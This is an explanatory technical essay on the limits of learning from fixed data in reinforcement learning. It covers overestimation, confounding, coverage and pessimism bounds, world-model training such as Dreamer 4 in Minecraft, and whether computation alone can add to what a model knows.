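A learner that only has to match the earlier policy can copy it. To do better, it has to take some actions that the earlier policy rarely or never took, and the log has the least data on those actions. Researchers call this distributional shift, meaning that the new policy meets situations and chooses actions that differ from those in its training data. This does more damage than it would if the learner picked unfamiliar actions at random, because it tends to pick the ones whose value it has overestimated.

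### Choosing the highest estimate

Many offline methods estimate each action's value, the total reward that will follow it, and the policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the log contains so many trials of one action that its estimate is almost exactly right, at 10. Ten other actions are each worth 8, but the log has only a few trials of each, so their estimates scatter around 8 with a typical error of 5. Each of these rare actions has about a one-in-three chance of looking better than the common action, and the chance that at least one does is more than 98%. The policy will therefore almost always take the rare action with the highest estimate, which averages nearly 16 even though the action is worth only 8.

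Choosing the highest estimate created the bias in this example, even though each estimate was unbiased on its own. Picking the top scorer on a noisy test selects partly for luck in the same way.

A learner that can try actions itself soon corrects an overestimate. It tries the overrated action, receives about 8, lowers its estimate and chooses something else. Overestimates can even be useful, because they lead the learner to try actions it knows little about. A learner with only a log can't test the action, so its estimate stays too high. More training on the same log doesn't help, because the estimate still rests on the same few lucky trials.

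The log may also contain no trials of an action, in which case the learner has to guess from similar cases. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gives an example with two situations and two actions, A and B. Action A earns one point in the first situation, and every other choice earns nothing. The best policy takes A in the first situation, then B in the second to get back to the first. The log contains only the actions of this best policy. A simple learner that values an action by its nearest recorded example has only one example of each, so it gives each action the same value in both situations. If each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less, it values A at about 5.3 and B at about 4.7. The learner therefore chooses A in both situations and earns nothing in the second.

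### How errors pass back through a long task

Most useful tasks take many steps, and the reward may come only at the end. One way to judge a new policy is to find recorded attempts in which the earlier policy happened to make the same choices. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why this quickly becomes impractical. If the earlier policy chose at random between two actions at each step, only about one attempt in a million would match a given 20-step plan, and each further step would double the number of attempts needed. But different attempts often pass through the same situations, so a learner could combine the start of one with the end of another.

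The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, does this by building each estimate on the next one:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over the next actions a′

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The discount γ is at or just below 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The learner applies this rule to every record in the log many times, so its estimates for the early steps of a task gradually come to reflect rewards at the end.

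Errors travel back along the same path. "Best" in the formula means "highest estimate", so the update selects overestimates during training, just as the policy does when it acts. Suppose the learner overvalues an unrecorded action at step 50 by 100 points, enough to make it look like the best choice there. With a discount of 0.99, the action that leads to step 50 then looks 99 points too good, the one before it 98 points, and an action 50 steps earlier about 60 points. The learner overvalues these earlier actions even if the log contains thousands of records of them.

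In ordinary prediction, by contrast, the learner compares its guess with an observed answer. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, identifies the use of estimates as targets as the reason that biases compound over many steps. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact version of this for a fixed policy in a task without chance events. Call the gap between an estimate and the reward-plus-next-estimate it should equal a one-step error. The total error at any point is then the sum of all the one-step errors from there to the end:

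error at step *t* = *e*(*t*) + *e*(*t*+1) + … + *e*(*H*−1), where *H* is the length of the task

If 100 steps remain and each one-step error is typically 1 in size, the total error is typically about 10 when the errors are independent and 100 when they all have the same sign. Training minimises the one-step errors, so a learner with a small training loss can still make very inaccurate predictions about the outcome of a long task.

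### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They used DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous movement, mainly to control a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop. One DDPG agent practised in the simulator and produced data. A second DDPG agent learned only from those data, and the researchers repeated each test with five random seeds. They tried three kinds of log:

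- The second agent received all one million steps from the first agent's training, during which the first agent had added a lot of random noise to its actions for variety.
- Both agents trained side by side for a million steps from the same growing store of data, which only the first agent added to.
- The second agent received a million steps recorded from an expert, which was a DDPG agent that had finished training.

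The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. When the two trained side by side, the gap was large in every trial, although they used the same algorithm and data. With the expert's data, the second agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have chosen, its value estimates rose out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

Two further results support the explanation that unfamiliar actions caused the failure. A modified algorithm that considered only actions similar to those in the log matched or beat the agent that had produced the data on every task. And on two very simple problems, balancing a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, ordinary DDPG learned well from just 5,000 random steps, because random movement covered most of what could happen. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported a similar failure in Atari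 video games, where the standard algorithms, trained on data from a single policy, scored below both that policy and an agent that could play for itself.

### An active agent and its passive twin

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) bases its design on a 1963 psychology experiment. Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things, but only one controlled where they moved. Only the animal in control developed normal vision.

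Ostrovski and colleagues trained two copies of a DQN-type agent. The active agent learned by playing an Atari game for up to 200 million steps. The passive agent played only when it was tested. It trained on the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random starting weights. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn properly from data that had been enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than three-quarters of situations on average.

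A second version of the experiment also removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing to produce data. The copy started out as good as the original and trained on those data. Its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, so the passive agent had trouble keeping a skill as well as acquiring one.

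Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the passive agent fails because its neural network generalises wrongly from data that cover too few of the alternatives, and that the Bellman update amplifies this failure but does not cause it. They gave the passive agent its twin's estimates as targets, so that its own errors could not pass back through the update. This stopped the overestimation relative to the twin but closed only a small part of the performance gap. The copied agent collapsed even when they dropped the Bellman update and trained it to predict the scores that had actually followed each action. It learned to predict those scores well, but it misjudged actions that its twin had rarely taken, and a few wrong choices led it into situations where its estimates were even worse. The passive agent also got worse with more training on the same data. The data became more useful when the active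 agent played more randomly.

The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. But both agents played throughout this test and kept their own stores of data, so these shares of training data don't show how little play would have been enough.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found the same gap between active and passive agents with two different optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that seemed better suited to fixed data. These agents learned a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trained their policies on experience simulated by that model. A closed system would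 do something similar if it built a simulator from its corpus and practised inside it.

The passive agents still tended to do worse across 31 simulated robot tasks and simple games. Because they practised only inside the world model, their policies learned to exploit its mistakes, such as a route that worked only in the model. An active agent would have tried the route, failed, and corrected the model. In one maze, the active agent's final path ran through places it had typically visited 650 times during training. The passive agent's path ran through places typically visited about 55 times, and the agent never reached the goal.

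Chen and colleagues also measured how much real experience the passive agent needed to recover its performance. Letting it collect 10% of its data itself was generally enough. A version that collected data only when its world model was doing unusually badly needed 5.67% on average, but it also needed regular test runs in the real environment to detect when this was happening. Training on expert data alone made the problem worse, because experts seldom face the situations that a learner's mistakes lead to. An AI system may therefore learn less from a corpus of finished, successful work than from one that also records failed attempts.

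Other results are more encouraging for fixed data. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) recorded everything DQN agents did while learning 60 Atari games, from their first attempts to their best play. Each agent's log held about 50 million steps per game. Standard DQN, trained only on this log, beat the fully trained original on just 17 games, but a new method that trained on random mixtures of many value estimates beat the original on 49. A learner can therefore do better than the best policy in its log if the log is large and varied and the algorithm is good.

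Ostrovski and colleagues think the size of the log explains why these results differ from theirs, but giving their own passive agent a larger store mostly delayed its decline. Agarwal and colleagues also tested their agents periodically in the real games and reported the best results. A closed system could not use such tests to decide when to stop training.

A large and varied log is not always enough, however. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four long simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. They chose the data and goals so that distributional shift and poor coverage should not be a problem. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Much larger networks didn't fix this.

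Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of the tasks. In a simpler test, the learner had to memorise which of two actions was correct at each point in a chain of up to 4,096. As the chain grew, a learner that passed values back one step at a time lost performance faster than one that passed them back 64 steps at a time. This is compatible with the finding that, in Atari games, the Bellman update only amplifies a failure caused by gaps in the data. Park and colleagues had removed such gaps, and the accumulated small errors were enough to cause failure by themselves.

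When a learner passes values back in jumps of 64 recorded steps, it also counts every mistake the earlier policy made in those steps, as if the new policy would repeat it. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues designed a method that follows the recorded actions only while the learner rates them at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. It outperformed both short jumps and fixed long jumps on long tasks. Better algorithms can therefore fix part of the problem without new data.

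All these experiments used games and simulated robots. A language model in pretraining learns to predict text and does not search for the action with the highest estimated value, so it largely avoids the overestimation problem. The problem returns when developers train the model against a frozen reward model, because no new ratings correct the reward model's overestimates.

### Hidden causes

Overestimation comes from having too little data about some actions. A learner can also misjudge actions that are well covered in the log, if the earlier policy based its choices on something the log doesn't record.

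Suppose a hospital has treated some patients with a drug and not others. Of 200 patients, 100 were severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Doctors gave the drug to most of the severe patients and few of the mild ones:

| Patients | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 45 of 90 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Mild | 10 of 10 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| All | 55 of 100 (55%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

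The drug helps both groups. But if the log doesn't record severity, the learner has only the bottom row, in which patients without the drug do far better. The drug looks harmful because doctors gave it to the patients most likely to die. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

A learner that relies on the bottom row will withhold the drug from everyone and predict that 84% will survive. At the rates in the table, only 60% would. This is worse than the result of the doctors' choices that generated the log, under which 139 of the 200 patients, or about 70%, survived. Giving everyone the drug would have saved 75%.

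More records of the same kind would not help, because even ten million patients would only make the learner more certain of the figures 55% and 84%. Pessimism, the usual remedy for overestimation, would not help either, because it lowers the estimates for actions with few records, and the log documents both choices equally well. The same bottom row could come from a hospital where the drug really is harmful and the patients are all alike, so no algorithm could tell the two hospitals apart from these records alone.

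An experiment could reveal the drug's effect. If the hospital assigned the drug by coin toss, severity would no longer affect who received it, and survival would be about 75% with the drug and 60% without. Recording severity would also work if no other hidden factor mattered. The problem is likely to be common in a corpus of human decisions, because people often act on things they notice but never write down.

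### What a corpus of experiments can teach

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that a system trained only to fit observed data can't get beyond associations, whatever it optimises. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data can include the results of experiments, which are still evidence about causes when someone else reads them. A corpus contains many trial reports, laboratory results and accounts of programmers finding a bug by changing one thing at a time. If it includes a randomised trial of the hospital's drug, a model can learn the right answer from that trial.

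Such reports can answer only questions that somebody has already tested. Lampinen and colleagues therefore asked whether a learner could also learn a way of experimenting that works on new questions. They built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others and the connections differed between systems. An expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best change. The learner never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's actions.

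In the training examples, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the learner on systems in which the strongest influence on E ran through D. The learner ran its own experiments, found the new connection and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to simpler rules based on correlations. In another test with ten variables, the learner received a hint about which ones mattered and chose the right ones to experiment on, even in combinations it had never seen.

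The learner needed varied training examples. The main experiment used 1,277 different patterns of connection, and with only 195 the learner did poorly on new patterns.

Explanations in words helped too. Lampinen and colleagues trained some learners on data in which the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the learners could not tell from the data alone which feature mattered. Learners that also had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer coincided, and the same held for colour and texture. Human text is full of such explanations, so a language model may resolve some confounded cases that a log without explanations would not settle. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply an experimental strategy to a new feature after four examples in its prompt, but only if the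 examples included explanations or reasoning.

These systems were small and allowed few possible experiments. Real causes are much harder to separate, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that even scientists still argue about confounding in medicine. Knowing how to experiment also doesn't tell a learner what the result will be. When the researchers let the learner only watch the new system, it did much worse than when it could intervene, even though they had trained it for that condition.

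How much a closed system could gain from a learned experimental strategy therefore depends on what it is allowed to test. At degree 4, it could apply the strategy to its own programs and training runs and discover things about learning algorithms that no text contains. It could also use the strategy to choose a trial for an untested drug, but somebody would still have to run the trial.

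## Coverage and pessimism: how much a fixed log can support

Passive agents often failed to learn Atari games from another agent's data, but when the log was large and varied, some learners beat the agent that had produced it. Theorists compare logs by coverage, which is how well the data represent the situations and actions that a good policy would produce. They can use a log's coverage to prove how good a policy a learner can get from it, and in some cases that no learner could do better.

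### Measuring coverage

The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient. For every combination of a situation *s* and an action *a*, it compares how often a policy would produce that combination with how often the log contains it. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

C = max *p*(*s*, *a*) / *q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *p* is the combination's share of the policy's steps and *q* is its share of the log's records. Suppose a driving policy would brake on ice in 1% of its steps, and braking on ice makes up 0.01% of the log. The ratio is then 100. If the log contains no braking on ice, the ratio is infinite. The policy that produced the log has a coefficient of 1.

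Jiang and Xie show that, under favourable assumptions about what the learner can represent, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most proportional to √(C/*n*), where C is the policy's coverage coefficient and *n* is the number of records. A policy with C = 100 therefore needs about 100 times as much data as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee.

Early guarantees required the log to cover every policy the learner might consider. Che points out that this is demanding in Go because almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the log would have to cover an astronomical number of positions. The requirement is just as hard to meet in a tree-shaped task, where each choice leads to a new situation. Twenty choices between two actions produce about a million paths, and however people collect the log, at least one path has a coefficient of a million or more.

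Covering one good policy is much easier than covering every possible policy. A log of competent human driving covers that way of driving, even if it contains nothing about most of the things a car could do. But the good policy isn't identified in advance, and the learner tends to overestimate the value of actions with few records.

### Choosing by the low estimate

Pessimism deals with this by using a cautiously low estimate of each action's value. Suppose a log records trials of three options, with each trial scored between 0 and 1, and nobody has tried a fourth option. After *n* trials of an option, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a range that contains the option's true average at least 95% of the time. The range extends √(1.84/*n*) on either side of the observed average.

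| Option | Trials | Observed average | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 100 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| C | 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |

A learner that picks the highest observed average chooses C because of two good results. A pessimistic learner chooses A, which may be a mistake, since B could easily be better. If B kept averaging 0.65, about 114 more trials would lift its low estimate above A's, but a fixed log can't supply them. D could be the best option or the worst, and we can't tell which from the log.

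Pessimism guarantees that, if every true value lies within its range, the learner loses at most the width of X's range by not choosing some other option X. For B, that is 0.27. The proof is that the chosen option is worth at least its low estimate, which is at least as high as X's low estimate, and X's true value can exceed X's low estimate by no more than the width of X's range. This bound doesn't depend on how often the remaining options were tried. Adding a hundred barely tested options would make the highest observed average a much worse guide, but it would hardly weaken the pessimistic guarantee, since the ranges would only need to be slightly wider to all hold at once.

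Jiang and Xie note that "cautious" can mean more than one thing. The rule above maximises the value the learner can be sure of. A different rule minimises regret, the amount by which the choice could fall short of the best option. The data don't determine which rule to use. If only A and B were available, regret could be as high as 0.23 for A and 0.13 for B, so minimising regret would mean choosing B.

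### From one choice to a whole task

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the guarantee to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the log, subtracts a penalty at least as large as the likely error, and passes the reduced value back to the step before. When there are few enough situations to count the records for each one separately, the penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the log contains that action in that situation.

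With high probability, the learned policy's total reward then falls short of the best policy's by no more than

2 × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₕ)

where each *u* is the average penalty at one step along the best policy's path, and *h* is the number of steps. If a task has ten steps and the penalty at each is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2. Four times as many records of those steps would halve it to 1.

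Only the best policy's path enters the sum, although the learner doesn't know that path. The bound therefore doesn't loosen when the log contains a million records of a common mistake, or only one record of a dead end. Jin and colleagues divide the shortfall of any such learner into two main parts. One comes from choosing actions whose value the learner has overestimated, and the penalty removes it. The other comes from uncertainty about the best path, and no algorithm can remove it. They prove that for any algorithm there is some task and some log on which the shortfall is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. This limit matches their algorithm's guarantee up to factors that grow with the length of the task and the number of features describing it. The result holds for tasks in which rewards and the chances of reaching each next situation are linear functions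 of known features.

By the same reasoning, the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well, even if it isn't the best policy. That policy can be better than the one that produced the log. For example, if the policy that produced the log chose the right action only one time in ten in every situation, a large log would still contain many records of the right action and evidence that it worked better. Che writes that no algorithm can outperform the behaviour in the data without further interaction, but that argument concerns rewards whose path is missing from the log. It doesn't apply when the log contains every step of a better policy.

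Jiang and Xie describe a variant for users who mainly want to avoid making things worse. It scores each candidate policy by its guaranteed improvement over the policy that produced the log. Because the logging policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, the learner can always fall back on it, and never does worse than it as long as the true environment is in the learner's remaining set of plausible environments.

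All these guarantees assume that the log comes from the environment in which the new policy will act, which is false for a market whose customers' tastes have since changed. They also assume that outcomes depend only on what the log records, but the hospital's records omitted how ill its patients were.

Neural networks add a practical problem, because nobody has a reliable way to compute how uncertain a large network is about each action. Programmers use approximations instead, and a common one is to train two networks and take the lower of their estimates. If they value an action at 10 and 6, the result is 6, which is their average of 8 minus half the gap between them. But both networks learn from the same log, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and Xie say that approximations of this general kind break the theoretical guarantees, even when they work well in practice.

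### Recombining pieces of the log

A learner can produce a better run than any in its log by joining parts of different runs, as the Bellman update does. Suppose a task has ten stages and the log's author makes the right choice half the time at each. Only 1 run in 1,024 gets all ten right, so a learner that needs examples of complete successful runs would have about one to learn from, on average, in a log of 1,000.

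However, if the task goes through the same ten stages whatever the author chooses, a log of 1,000 runs contains about 500 records of the right choice at each stage. The perfect policy makes that choice every time and the author makes it half the time, so the stepwise ratio is only 2. A learner can therefore assemble a policy that makes all ten right choices, even though the logged runs average five.

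This stops working if a wrong choice ends the run. Only about two of the 1,000 runs would then reach the tenth stage, and the coefficient for the last step would again be 1,024. The more often different runs pass through the same situations, the more a learner can recombine them.

Coverage also depends on what counts as the same situation. If the right choice depends on everything that has happened so far, each history is a separate situation. Jiang and Xie point out that working step by step then loses its advantage, because the learner again needs records of whole histories. This problem formally applies to a language model, whose situation is all the text so far, though the model can treat similar texts alike.

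### Why another pass does not extend coverage

Even if a learner gets a better policy from a log than the one that generated the data, starting again from that policy gives it no new evidence for improving further. The new policy hasn't acted, so the log contains each action as often as before, and the uncertainty about each is unchanged.

Jin and colleagues' lower limit applies to every algorithm that takes the log as its input. This includes a procedure that trains a policy, uses it to rewrite the log, trains another policy on the result and repeats this a hundred times, because the whole procedure is still one algorithm with one log. More rounds can help a learner that hasn't yet extracted everything the log supports, but they can't take it past the limit.

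Repetition can do harm if the learner counts its own output as evidence. In the example with four options, a learner could generate 1,000 imaginary trials of C by copying the two real ones. If it treated the copies as real, C's low estimate would rise from 0.04 to 0.96 and C would become the cautious choice. If the learner could run 1,000 real trials of C, it would find out what C is worth.

A better learner can still get more from the same log, because coverage depends partly on the learner's knowledge of which situations are alike. Suppose a log contains patients who received 1 or 2 milligrams of a drug, and the new policy would give 3. The raw coefficient is infinite because no patient in the log received that dose. But if the effect is proportional to the dose, the existing records also determine the effect at 3 milligrams. Jiang and Xie give refined versions of the coefficient that require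 the log to cover the features that determine an action's value, rather than every action separately.

This gives some support to those who expect better learning algorithms to find much more in existing data. But the assumption the learner uses to extrapolate from 2 milligrams to 3 has to be true, and the learner can't confirm it from the log. If the drug becomes toxic at 3 milligrams, the learner will be confidently wrong. A broad corpus may help, since it could include pharmacology textbooks that describe where such effects usually level off.

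### When good coverage is not enough

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can fail even if the log covers every policy and the learner can represent the correct values. In their example, the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. The learner has two actions and two candidate value functions, one of which is guaranteed to be exactly right. In ordinary prediction, a few labelled examples would usually be enough to choose between two such candidates.

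The example comes down to a choice between a safe action, which always earns 3/8, and a risky action, which leads at random to one of a huge number of rooms. Each room leads either to a prize worth 1 or to nothing. The risky action's chance of reaching the prize is 1/4 in one possible world, where the safe action is better, and 1/2 in the other, where the risky action is better.

The log shows what happens after each room, but it also includes decoy rooms, which the risky action never leads to. Decoys lead either to nothing or to a separate exit whose reward the log doesn't record. The numbers are chosen so that the totals come out the same in both worlds:

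| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real rooms, as a share of all rooms | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a real room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the separate exit from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Room records that end in the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Room records that end in the separate exit | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Room records that end in nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

To tell the worlds apart, the learner has to work out which rooms are real. The log shows some of the rooms the risky action led to, but the learner has to find those same rooms again in the records of what follows. With far more rooms than records, almost no room appears twice. Foster and colleagues show that the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations. With 10⁹⁰ situations, that is roughly 10³⁰ records. A learner that could act could tell the worlds apart by taking the risky action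 a few dozen times and counting the prizes.

Che compares the decoys to records of a cleaning robot sitting on a shelf that it could never have reached by itself. In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues exclude such records by allowing only those that some policy could have produced. The amount of data needed still grows either with the number of situations or exponentially with the coefficient or the length of the task.

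Both theorems rely on actions having random results. If an action in a given situation always has the same result, good coverage and a correct set of candidate functions are enough to learn from a fixed log. Proof checkers and most computer programs behave this way, so the theorems count least against such learning in fields where AI already has mechanical checkers.

Later work has found other conditions under which learning is feasible, meaning that the data needed don't depend on the number of situations and grow only moderately with everything else. One condition is that the learner can represent the result of every Bellman update it might make, as well as the final values. This is an awkward condition, because enlarging the set of functions a network can represent may break it. Another is that the log consists of complete runs. Che's survey of the results includes these cases, some of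 which also assume that values are linear in known features:

| What the log covers | What the learner can represent | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | The value of every policy | No |
| Every policy, in separate records | The value of every policy | No |
| Every policy, in complete runs | The value of every policy | Yes |
| Every policy | The result of every Bellman update | Yes |
| One good policy, in complete runs | The value of one policy | No |
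| One good policy | The result of every Bellman update, with rewards free of chance | Yes |

A "feasible" case can still require a lot of data and computation. In the guarantee for complete runs, from Tkachuk and colleagues (2024), doubling the coefficient multiplies the number of runs needed by 16, and doubling the length of the task multiplies it by 128. Their algorithm also takes an impractical amount of computation. The last row comes from Golowich and Moitra (2024), whose algorithm runs in reasonable time. Che suspects that complete runs covering one good policy are enough when the learner can represent the value of every policy, but knows of no result on this.

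A system choosing among its own attempts faces the same difficulty. Jiang and Xie consider a learner with two value functions, one of them exactly right, and explain that the standard methods can't identify the right one from the log without further assumptions. A method that compares candidates in pairs works but needs a stronger and more complicated form of coverage. A closed system therefore can't count on training many versions of itself and keeping the best, unless it has a verifier to identify it.

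All these bounds are for the worst case. An upper bound guarantees success on every task that meets its conditions, so most tasks may need much less data. A lower bound means that every algorithm fails on at least one task of the given kind, but most tasks of that kind may still be easy. Foster and colleagues chose their numbers to make the totals cancel exactly, and a real log need not have that structure. The upper bounds are also hard to apply, because a policy's coefficient depends on where the policy would go in the real environment, which a learner with only a log generally can't measure.

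### Practising inside a learned world model

A learner can also use the log to build a world model and then train inside it indefinitely. According to Jiang and Xie, the guarantees for this approach closely resemble those for learning values directly and require the same kind of coverage. A model that fits the log well is accurate where the log has data and may be wrong elsewhere. The pessimistic version keeps every model that fits the log about equally well and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

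*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested how far practice of this kind can go. Its agent, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to gather materials, make a series of tools and dig up a diamond. The log contained 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with the video, the players' actions and labels for events such as obtaining an item.

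A network first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task had succeeded. Finally, the agent practised inside the frozen world model, starting from recorded moments and learning from the network's predicted rewards. A penalty kept it from moving too far from its imitation of the players.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. A fixed list of tasks guided it towards the diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe, which takes many more steps, in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on far more data, learned to imitate the same players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent learned to imitate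 270,000 hours of YouTube play, about 100 times as much data, and rarely got beyond making sticks.

Dreamer 4's final stage of training, practice inside the world model, raised its success rates over imitation, especially for harder items, and made it faster. The agent therefore got more from the log than imitation had, with no new data. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, agents that practised inside learned models tended to exploit the models' mistakes. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the players' behaviour may have helped to prevent this, although Jiang and Xie regard such penalties as a weak safeguard in general.

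Dreamer 4 was still far worse than an experienced player. An earlier version that learned by playing the game needed no human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. That means each agent found a diamond at some point during training, so the result isn't directly comparable with a success rate per episode.

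Hafner and colleagues also had people play inside the world model, to see whether it responded correctly to actions that nobody had recorded in that exact situation. The players completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes changed by themselves.

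A further experiment tested coverage almost directly. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look quite different from its ordinary landscape. When the researchers left both out of the training videos, the model predicted scenes in the Nether poorly. They then included videos of both regions but withheld the players' actions there. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, its predictions of what actions would do in those regions scored 76% and 80% on two measures of image accuracy. The model needed video of the regions, but it could predict the effects of actions there largely from actions recorded elsewhere.

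## Whether computation alone can add to what a model knows

Training again on a fixed log gives a learner no new evidence. More generally, a theorem in information theory shows that processing data can't create information about the world. But the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to use that information, which is the main obstacle for many tasks. It therefore doesn't rule out that a model could learn something by writing text, checking it and training on it.

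### What the theorem rules out

The data processing inequality concerns a fact about the world, *W*, some recorded data, *X*, and anything, *Y*, that a system produces from the data without looking at the world again. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it as

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*)

Here I(*X*; *W*) is the mutual information between the data and the fact, which is the average number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about the fact. Processing the data can preserve or lower this number but can't raise it.

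Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and the corpus contains one relevant report, of a kind that is right 90% of the time. The report supplies about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. Even if a model rewrites the report many times, debates it with copies of itself and trains on the debates, its conclusion will be right at most 90% of the time unless somebody runs a new trial.

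The inequality also covers most of what happens at degrees 3 and 4, where a closed system may use mechanical checkers and training runs. A proof checker's verdict follows from its rules. The result of a training run follows from the code, the data and the random numbers, so in principle anyone could calculate it. Neither gives the system information about the outside world that it didn't already have in some form.

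### What a learner with limited computation can extract

However, a model may be unable to use information that it already has in some form. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by the theorem's measure, someone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about how to play. In practice, that person can't find the best move because deriving it would take far too much computation. AlphaZero started with the rules and a short training program, and ended with megabytes of weights that encode openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. Finzi and colleagues point out that standard information theory counts almost none of this as information because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

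They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power and call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Imagine sending someone a dataset in two parts: a program that predicts the data, and the corrections needed where its predictions fall short. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit, pick the one with the smallest total

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average length of the corrections. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity. The corrections measure whatever still looks random within that time limit.

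A string of alternating 0s and 1s has low epiplexity because a very short program predicts all of it. Coin tosses also have low epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than chance, so corrections make up nearly the whole message. Epiplexity is high when a long program removes more bits of correction than it adds in length. To estimate it roughly, researchers train a network on the data and add up how far its loss at each point in training exceeds its final loss. The sum is small if the loss drops immediately or never drops, and large if it declines slowly for a long time.

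Finzi and colleagues used this measure to test whether computation can create something worth learning. They took rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, and updated every cell by a fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its two neighbours. They gave a network a random starting row and trained it to predict the row 48 updates later. Under rule 15, the network soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress because the results looked random to it. Under rule 54, its loss kept falling as it learned more structure. The three rules are equally short, and generating the data took the same amount of computation for each. A closed system can therefore produce learnable data from a short rule and random starting rows, but the same amount of computation can also produce data that is trivial or looks random.

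Rearranging existing data can help too. One experiment compared two ways of writing out recorded chess games. When the moves come first, a network can work out the final position by applying the moves in order. When the final position comes first, the network has to infer which moves could have led there. The network trained on position-first games predicted them less well but learned more structure from them. After further training, it matched the moves-first network at chess puzzles and clearly beat it at judging which side was ahead.

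A learner can acquire a skill that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a model predicting the name revealed at the end of a murder mystery. The model has to solve the case, whereas the author may simply have chosen the murderer and then planted the clues. In their test, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and a network received the table with some parts missing. The network learned to estimate the missing parts from the sequence, which the program never had to do. This weakens Silver and Sutton's argument that a model trained on human data mostly stays within human competence, although it doesn't give the model facts that its sources lacked.

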